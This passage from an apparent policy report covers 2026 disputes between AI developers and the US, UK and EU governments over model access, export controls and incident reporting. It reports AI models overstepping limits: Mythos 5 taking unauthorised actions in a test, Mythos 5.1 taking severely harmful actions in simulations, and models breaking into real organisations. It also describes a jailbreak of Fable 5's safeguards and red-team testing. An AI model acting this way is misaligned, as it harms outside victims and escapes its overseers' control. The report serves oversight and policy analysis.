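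The latest reported position going into December 2026 comes from Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published on November 13. Anthropic had challenged the D.C. Circuit's ruling, but the FASCSA designation remained in force. The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its contracts, and it had set itself a deadline of September 30 for ending all work involving Anthropic. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider measures. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

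### The channels that stayed open

Anthropic and CAISI kept their testing agreement during the dispute and renegotiated it. Officials also still wanted to know about Anthropic's next model. On April 7 the company announced that it would offer Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and later gave government partners access.

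Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17, and Anthropic described the talks to the court as "productive and constructive". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports from around the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, and that the NSA had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

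Fear of what the model could do seems to have helped bring the government and Anthropic back into contact. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, worried about its effect on the financial sector. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, took his concerns seriously and helped reopen communication with the company. Officials could not easily judge the danger to banks without Anthropic's help, and they did not have to settle the argument about autonomous weapons to get it.

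Despite improved relations with Anthropic, in April the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, within days of choosing him to run CAISI. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, according to a department official, the department decided to go in another direction while Burns was still in onboarding. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The two accounts are compatible, since the department did not explain why it changed its mind.

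An ordinary reason for caution was that CAISI sees unreleased models from Anthropic's rivals, who might not want a recent Anthropic employee in charge there. But Burns's LinkedIn profile listed his job at Anthropic from December 2024, so the department could have considered this before it chose him. It could also have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had not worked at Anthropic, and by June he was negotiating with its executives himself, according to a Politico report cited in Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*.

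### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Those negotiations concerned a second dispute, which began around the start of June. The administration threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation had access to Mythos. The White House said the organisation had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened. The source also said Anthropic had always worked with the government on expanding access (*"They screwed us"*, 2026).

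On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) that made the model identify software vulnerabilities. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Bessent about the jailbreak.

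Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at 5:21 p.m. the next day. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere or giving any foreign national access, even one living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models.

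This restriction led to the suspension of Fable 5, though the government did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone late on June 12, three days after launch. Fable 5 returned on July 1, about 18 days later.

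The jailbreak explains the timing of the export controls, but they were an odd response to it because the letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving American criminals, who could have used the same jailbreak. Export lawyers also doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority to impose them, because people normally use these models over the internet without receiving a copy. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

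The letter gave no details of what had alarmed the government, and officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to work out for itself which report the officials meant. The two sides then talked almost every day, and three of Anthropic's senior technical staff were due at the Commerce Department on June 15. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

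Anthropic tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small model Haiku 4.5. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it said blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also increased the number of harmless programming requests that were blocked.

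According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's finding would be valuable independent evidence, but this account of it comes from the company with the most to gain, and CAISI had stopped publishing reports that month.

On June 26, Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises could make the channel much more useful. But they are poor evidence that Anthropic trusted the government more, because it made them just after learning that the government could take its main product off the market in an evening.

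### What each side believed

The table lists the main things that each side said it believed about the other, or about the other's models.

| Belief | Held by | What emerged | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | Pentagon | False for models already installed; the government dropped the claim | Court case |
| Anthropic wanted to approve military operations | Pentagon | Lin found only the two contract limits and an offer of exceptions | Court case, with no sign that the Pentagon agreed |
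| Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in an operation | Pentagon | Amodei said it had no objection, but Michael repeated the charge | Direct contact, without success |
| The jailbreak made Fable 5 unusually dangerous | Commerce Department | Weaker models could do the same, by Anthropic's account | Tests and meetings |
| Anthropic refused to deal with the jailbreak | Administration officials | Anthropic denied refusing, and later blocked the technique | Meetings; the dispute about its first response remains |
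| The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its views | Anthropic | Lin largely agreed; the D.C. Circuit did not | Unresolved |
| The government had approved Fable 5's release | Anthropic | Officials said the company had failed to honour the June 2 order | Unresolved |

The claim about disabling Claude is the clearest example of a false belief. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon or a contractor has installed it, and cannot see what users type into it. Anthropic has to train a replacement to change the model's behaviour, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test the replacement before use. The government offered nothing to contradict this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

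After the correction, government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic could build its moral views into a future version before delivering it. Testing might catch some such changes, but it can't prove that a supplier will never make them. The government won in the D.C. Circuit even without the claim that Anthropic could manipulate installed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

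Officials also probably did not believe everything they said. Lin pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a threat, and that the government later wanted to collaborate on Mythos. These positions could be consistent, because a department can depend on a supplier it distrusts, and dependence makes the distrust more urgent. It is harder to explain why Michael called the risk unacceptable on March 2 and wrote on March 4 that a contract was very close. If the accusation was a way of applying pressure, better information would not have changed it, because it did not come from a misjudgement.

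The dispute about an approval role looks more like a real misunderstanding. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the limits, but a commander might well hear it as a demand to ask a company's permission in the middle of a battle. The two sides had three months to agree on exceptions in advance, so they could have solved this problem by talking.

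A direct denial from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, did not settle the allegation that the company had objected to an operation. Michael based the allegation on a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software supplier. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in that case, but Michael still included the allegation in his memo. He may not have believed Amodei, or he may have taken the remark as a sign of what Anthropic would do next time.

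Amodei was just as suspicious of the Pentagon's motives. In an internal memo of February 27, which The Information published on March 4, he told staff that officials disliked Anthropic because it did not support Trump, favoured regulation and had kept its red lines. He also called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about their new deal "straight up lies". Trump's insults support part of this explanation. However, Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety rules for years while the Pentagon kept buying Claude, so the company's politics alone can't explain why the break came in February.

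Neither side has published the messages that might show whether the government approved Fable 5. Anthropic says it received explicit approval. Officials told Axios that the company had failed to honour the June 2 order, and one complained that people who had argued for giving Anthropic a chance now felt "They screwed us". But the order created no power to approve a release, and the White House did not finish the order's voluntary framework until August. An official who tested the model and raised no objection might have thought he had promised nothing, and Anthropic might have taken his silence for consent. Written confirmation of what the tests covered, and of whether anyone in government wanted a delay, would have prevented such a misunderstanding.

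Anthropic called the June order "a misunderstanding", which was only partly right. Meetings and tests established facts missing from the original letter. But Lutnick lifted the controls based on the risks the models "now" presented, after Anthropic had changed its safeguards, so he did not concede that he had been wrong on June 12.

Communicating through the press mostly made the dispute worse. Officials were annoyed that Anthropic dismissed Amazon's report in a blog post and enlisted an outside expert whom they considered a "radical Democrat". One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the two sides "just speak in different languages". Miscommunication explains some of the anger, but the two sides also wanted different things.

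### Conflicts of interest

The Pentagon wanted to decide which lawful uses to make of the AI models it had bought, and Anthropic wanted to rule out two of those uses. By the end of February, both sides understood this disagreement well. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defends the Pentagon's position. He argues that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses leaves commanders uncertain whether an essential tool will work when they need it. Anthropic answered that it knew how its models failed and would not sell them for tasks where a failure could kill people or expose Americans to mass surveillance.

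Better evidence could narrow this dispute. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons largely because Claude was unreliable, so his objection would weaken if tests showed that a later model could operate them safely. Such tests would not weaken his objection to mass surveillance, because a more capable model would make the surveillance more effective.

The conflict was a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers. Lin said the Pentagon was always free to do so, and Amodei had offered to help. But the conflict does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military.

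In June the conflict was about how much risk to accept. Anthropic wanted to sell Fable 5 worldwide and thought no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. The government wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from foreign militaries, but had no agreed way to measure whether a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. With such a scale, Jassy could have told Bessent both that the problem existed and how serious it was. The two sides could still disagree about what score justifies withdrawing a model.

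## Britain's AI Security Institute and the American request to test first

AISI, Britain's government evaluator, also tests frontier models before release. Most of those models come from American companies, including Google, which owns London-based Google DeepMind. The US government can therefore influence which models AISI receives. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them.

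### How AISI gets its models

AISI cannot legally make a company hand over a model. Changing this would take legislation (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). AISI relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and some developers have also signed broader research agreements. In the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities*, for example, the UK government and Anthropic agree to keep studying the capabilities and security risks of AI systems through AISI.

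The minister Kanishka Narayan said that AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The government usually won't say which ones. Asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access that Google DeepMind gave it to Gemini 3, Narayan replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on such matters (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave the same answer in March about xAI's Grok, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This protects developers' secrets, but it also means the public may not find out when a company refuses AISI access.

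Developers have some reason to let AISI test their models, because it can tell them things they don't know. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. They also credit it with drawing top technical specialists into government, even though companies pay more. Its budget is about eight times its American counterpart's, and Business Standard calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body.

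Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company let government testers see the scores its classifiers gave each message. A tester could then see how close an attack had come to getting through and adjust the next attempt. During critical phases the two sides were in contact every day. AISI reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

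The developer gets skilled attackers who report what they find, and the government learns how well the safeguards hold. Most of the evidence that this works comes from the companies and AISI, which both want the arrangement to look good. However, developers keep bringing new models to AISI, which they would have little reason to do if the findings were useless.

### From access to a published result

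On December 1, 2026, AISI published results for two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, on Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test. Both models ran with their safeguards disabled. AISI had already tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September.

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started without passwords on a machine that could reach the network. They had to obtain the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the Windows computers in the research division. AISI gave them only the goal and did not plant a weakness for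 them to find.

GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The test had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

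AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. But some conditions made the test easier than AISI intended. A misconfigured router let the models disguise their traffic as internal and skip the outer machines. One important Windows protection was off, and no security team was watching. The result is therefore good evidence of a big improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but much weaker evidence about how a well-defended company would fare.

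The NCSC used the findings, which depended on Britain's access to American models, to advise British organisations. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, urged them to deal with vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any old systems they could not monitor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

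Neither The Jakarta Post nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions any change that OpenAI made because of the test. Anthropic did make changes after AISI found a problem with Claude Mythos 5 in the summer. AISI reported that the model had taken unauthorised actions during a test. A person rejected the code involved, and investigators found no real-world harm. In August Anthropic acknowledged failures in its security controls and the model's behaviour. It paused some outside hacking tests and tightened its containment and monitoring, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports.

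Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of the company's simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. AISI can take only part of the credit, because Anthropic was also responding to other tests in which its models had broken into real organisations. AISI was well placed to check whether the model had improved, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1.

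### September 2026

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners in Project Glasswing. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

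In its launch announcement, Anthropic had described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said it was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. The restriction does not fully explain the decision, because AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also limited to selected American organisations after a government review.

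At the same time, Parliament was having trouble getting information from AISI. On September 7 Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, to demand a meeting that the committee had first requested in July. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that AISI had taken until that week to respond and had then proposed a date when members would be away. He asked for a reply by September 15.

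In a letter to the committee that month, De Zoete acknowledged that AISI did not have Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had it, according to the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. Mint reported that he also pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra and wrote that AISI's relationships let it test models that represent "industry-wide capability jumps". An institute with limited staff does not need to test every model, but Mythos 5.1 was an important one to test because it had relaxed safeguards and came from a line of models known for hacking.

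On September 22 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Trump in New York the same day, during a trip when he promoted AISI as a leader in AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

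A senior American official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model", according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). If so, the policy might explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 three weeks earlier. It is harder to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with that model by then. Bloomberg, however, described the request as a change of policy.

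The British government did not publicly criticise the request. A spokesperson emphasised Britain's close work with Washington and the developers, and said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone". A public quarrel could have made it harder to regain access to the models.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan, by then a minister attending Cabinet, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He credited talks at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland.

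Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the loss of access at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI went without Mythos 5.1 for longer, as it had already lacked access for more than three weeks when Politico published its story. Narayan was cautious about the future, saying that anyone who relies on another country's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

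### Testing first and testing alone

CNA reported that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. There are decent reasons for a short delay. A model that can break into a hardened network may also find flaws in the systems of American banks and hospitals, and the owners need time to fix them. Each extra copy without safeguards is also one more that a spy could steal.

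These reasons do much less to justify keeping AISI out for a long time. Once a developer puts a model on sale, criminals can start looking for ways round its safeguards, and excluding AISI does nothing to stop them. Attacks on American hospitals are also unlikely to come from AISI. The remaining danger is that someone steals a version without safeguards, and the two governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on how to store it.

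Britain argues that the risks cross borders, and recent events support this. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June, and by December separate AI-assisted attacks had hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Testing a model in Washington also does not identify which systems a British hospital needs to repair.

The two positions are compatible if American agencies test quickly and then let AISI test the model. Britain might lose a week or two. If the Americans never finish, or never say that they have finished, AISI would lose the chance to test models before release. It could still test public models afterwards, but they would refuse many of its requests and attackers would already have access to them. It could not test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 at all.

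The United States would also lose something, because AISI is better funded than its American counterpart and finds flaws that American companies then fix. British findings reassure foreign customers who might not trust an American agency to judge American products, especially one that stopped publishing reports in June. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI. If that happened, other governments would have to rely on summaries from a country with a commercial interest in the results.

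A second tester is useful even when both governments have access to the same model. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. AISI, which tested only hacking, found that V4 Pro and another open model performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The tests measured different things, so both findings could be right, but an official who saw only one would be too confident about how far China trails.

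### The network of institutes

Governments have tried to share this work since November 2024, when they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped "safety" from the name, as Britain and the United States had done with their own institutes earlier that year.

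The closest cooperation has been between pairs of institutes. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of a joint test they had run on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute had also planned to work closely with the British one on giving feedback to Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026 AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and good practice in testing. Members of the wider network have also run joint exercises, including one in 2025 on AI agents, mainly to learn how to test the same system consistently across countries and languages.

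In the Claude test, both governments had the model. Alternatively, one government could have the model and send the other its results, which would avoid the risk of a second copy. But the British would have to trust the American choice of tasks, and they could not rerun the model to investigate a strange result. Developers' confidentiality terms might also prevent sharing. The benchmark under Trump's June order is classified, so even if Washington sent the scores to British officials with security clearance, they could not pass them on to a hospital.

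A better arrangement would be for AISI to send its tests to the United States. AISI publishes a free testing program called Inspect, which several other national institutes and some American evaluators already use. American testers could run a British test on a model they were not ready to share and return a full record of what it did. AISI could then check the record, though it would still rely on the Americans to run the test properly. This would work best for tests with a fixed set of tasks and badly for jailbreak searches, in which testers change their attack after every reply and depend on daily contact with the developer.

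None of this helps if the American government does not want to share. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published in June by the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the export controls on Anthropic's models might be only the start of wider restrictions. The October reversal is a reason to doubt this, but Britain secured it through ministerial lobbying and a royal reception, and different officials in Washington might not respond the same way.

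### Would a law help?

The obvious argument for giving AISI legal powers is that voluntary cooperation failed in September. A company that wants to cooperate might welcome a legal duty, because it could tell the White House that British law required it to. A law would also treat rivals equally. Now, a developer that shares its models bears the cost of testing and the risk of bad findings, while a competitor can decline without the public hearing about it.

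The government has so far preferred other methods. Narayan told the Commons in May 2026 that its approach was to build expertise through AISI, develop a private AI testing industry and regulate AI at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* reports that in October he promised to explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect services such as hospitals and utilities. A stronger bill could limit the damage from an attack, but would not give AISI a model to test.

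The strongest reason for doubt is the limited reach of British law. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until AISI had tested it. Companies that want British customers would probably comply, but if the US government told them not to, they might launch later in Britain instead. Anthropic, however, was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain, so a condition on British sales would not have applied. A law could also penalise a company's other business in Britain, but the US government would probably treat that as an attack on an American firm.

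Compulsion might also reduce what AISI learns from the companies that already cooperate. Anthropic gave testers its classifier scores and spoke to them daily, and this kind of help would be hard to require by statute. If AISI could also fine a company or block its product, lawyers would want to check what engineers told it. A separate regulator could hold those powers instead, with AISI as its technical adviser, but developers would still worry about what AISI passed on.

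Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They propose that it help British testing firms meet high standards and lead research on subjects such as how to verify what AI developers are doing. This is a sensible precaution, and Inspect shows that AISI can be useful to other testers without having access to every new model. But this work would not replace the warnings that the NCSC gets from tests like Zero Energy.

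A narrower law might do more good with less trouble. It could require developers to give AISI early access to models they intend to sell in Britain, and require AISI to tell a parliamentary committee, in private if necessary, whenever a company refuses. Neither requirement would have given AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but the committee would have heard about the refusal from AISI without waiting for the Financial Times to report it or for AISI to schedule a meeting.

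## Legal duties to report in the European Union and US states

The voluntary arrangements in Washington and London work only while both developers and governments want them to. The European Union and some US states also legally require developers to report certain events. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI (models that can handle many kinds of task), according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its reporting law in September 2025, and New York's governor signed one in December.

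### The European duty

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

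Article 3(49) of the Act, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident by its outcome. An AI system has to malfunction or be involved in an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these results:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
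- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained, with some justification, that many of these terms are vague. For example, an engineer cannot tell from the definition whether €400,000 of damage to a hospital's computers is serious harm to property.

The definition also fits the duty badly because it refers to an AI system, meaning a working product, while Article 55 binds the company that makes the underlying model. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* attributes this contradiction to the late addition of general-purpose models to the law. A customer that builds a product on someone else's model will often see an accident first, and the model's maker may learn of it only from the customer.

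The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it does not cover general-purpose models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* explains that the guidance deals with Article 73, a separate duty for "high-risk" AI systems such as those that screen job applicants. For general-purpose models, the Commission has issued a reporting template, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. Most of the detail about deadlines and what reports should contain comes from a voluntary code.

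### What the Code of Practice adds

A developer can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers only models with systemic risk. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. A company that does not sign still has the duties in Article 55 but must show compliance another way.

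Signatories send the AI Office documents before anything goes wrong. The first is the company's framework for judging and limiting the risks from its models. The company sends the office the full text within five business days of approving it, while the public may see only a summary.

The company must also give the office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, describes the safeguards and their limitations, and includes any available reports from outside testers, as far as confidentiality terms allow. It also outlines how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. The Code accepts that these plans may change, but they give the office information about a developer's intentions that governments otherwise struggle to get.

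If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late, provided it submits a shorter interim report without delay. The company can black out passages of a Model Report only if a national security law requires it to. Because the US government's cyber benchmark is classified, American developers might have to leave the most alarming test results out of their reports to the AI Office.

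For its most capable models, the company has to update the Model Report at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace the old one. It also has to update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. A near miss can do this, so the AI Office may learn of one even though near misses do not count as serious incidents. The Office will probably learn of it weeks later, since the Code only requires an update within a "reasonable" time.

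The deadline for the initial report of a serious incident depends on the harm. The company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must report even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was responsible.

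The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. If a model carried out a break-in in May and the company didn't learn of its involvement until September, the report would not be due until September. This gives companies an incentive not to look hard for incidents. The Code tries to counter this by requiring signatories to follow press and police reports, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users and other outsiders how to report an incident.

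In its initial report, the company gives the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved and the material showing its involvement. It also describes its response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company answers to the best of its knowledge and records what it does not yet know. While the incident is unresolved, it sends an updated report at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of the resolution, it sends a final report that adds a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and which safeguards failed. The final report must also mention any related pattern, such as a run of near misses.

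The company writes the incident report itself, including the root cause analysis. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation. If the AI Office doubts a root cause analysis, it has to use its own powers to check it.

### Powers to ask and to test

Those powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties did. Under Article 91, the AI Office can ask a provider for documentation and any other information needed to show that it complies. Each request must set a deadline, state its purpose and legal basis, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

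Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's answers to its questions are inadequate, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. Neither AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to accept an evaluation or provide this access.

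The fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The Commission can also order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data protection company, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a business more than a fine.

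The AI Office first used its powers in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first letters to August 24. Mondaq's date of August 29 cannot be right, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, had already described the letters in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* on August 26.

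Some developers of the most advanced models received letters with questions about how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, what happens to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received a separate set of letters with questions about copyright and training data.

It is less clear that anyone had to answer. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes the office's requests in general as legally binding, but also explains that, for the AI systems the office supervises, a company need not answer a simple request and risks a fine only if its answer is wrong or misleading. According to Euractiv, the Commission follows an unanswered request with another and can then fine the company for not responding.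 A developer could probably have ignored the August letter without immediate penalty, but few would want to begin that way with an authority that can remove their products from the market.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In October Euronews reported that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems in tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays the report, which The Next Web had not verified. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The AI Office could then use its legal power to require more, whereas an evaluator in the same position could only ask again. The Commission had not found a breach by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

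In May 2026, according to iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, the Commission welcomed OpenAI's offer to open up its cybersecurity model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times, but they had not discussed access. It is unclear whether the AI Office ever tested either company's model. The August questions about outside evaluators suggest that the office was still relying on developers' accounts of other people's tests. The office probably could not easily reach Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic did not offer it in Europe. A British law on sales would not have covered the model for the same reason.

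### Accidents before release

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Because of this exemption, lawyers doubt that the Act applies when a model escapes from an internal test. A Commission official told Euronews that it could apply if the escape affected the EU market.

Both readings are reasonable. A company that intends to keep a test in a closed environment has not chosen to test in the real world. But once the model is inside another company's servers, the closed environment has failed, and the harm to the victim is the same whether or not the product was released. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

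The Code partly supports the Commission's position, because signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and a company facing a fine would argue this. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, the reporting duty is weakest for unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

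### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has extra rules for "large" developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

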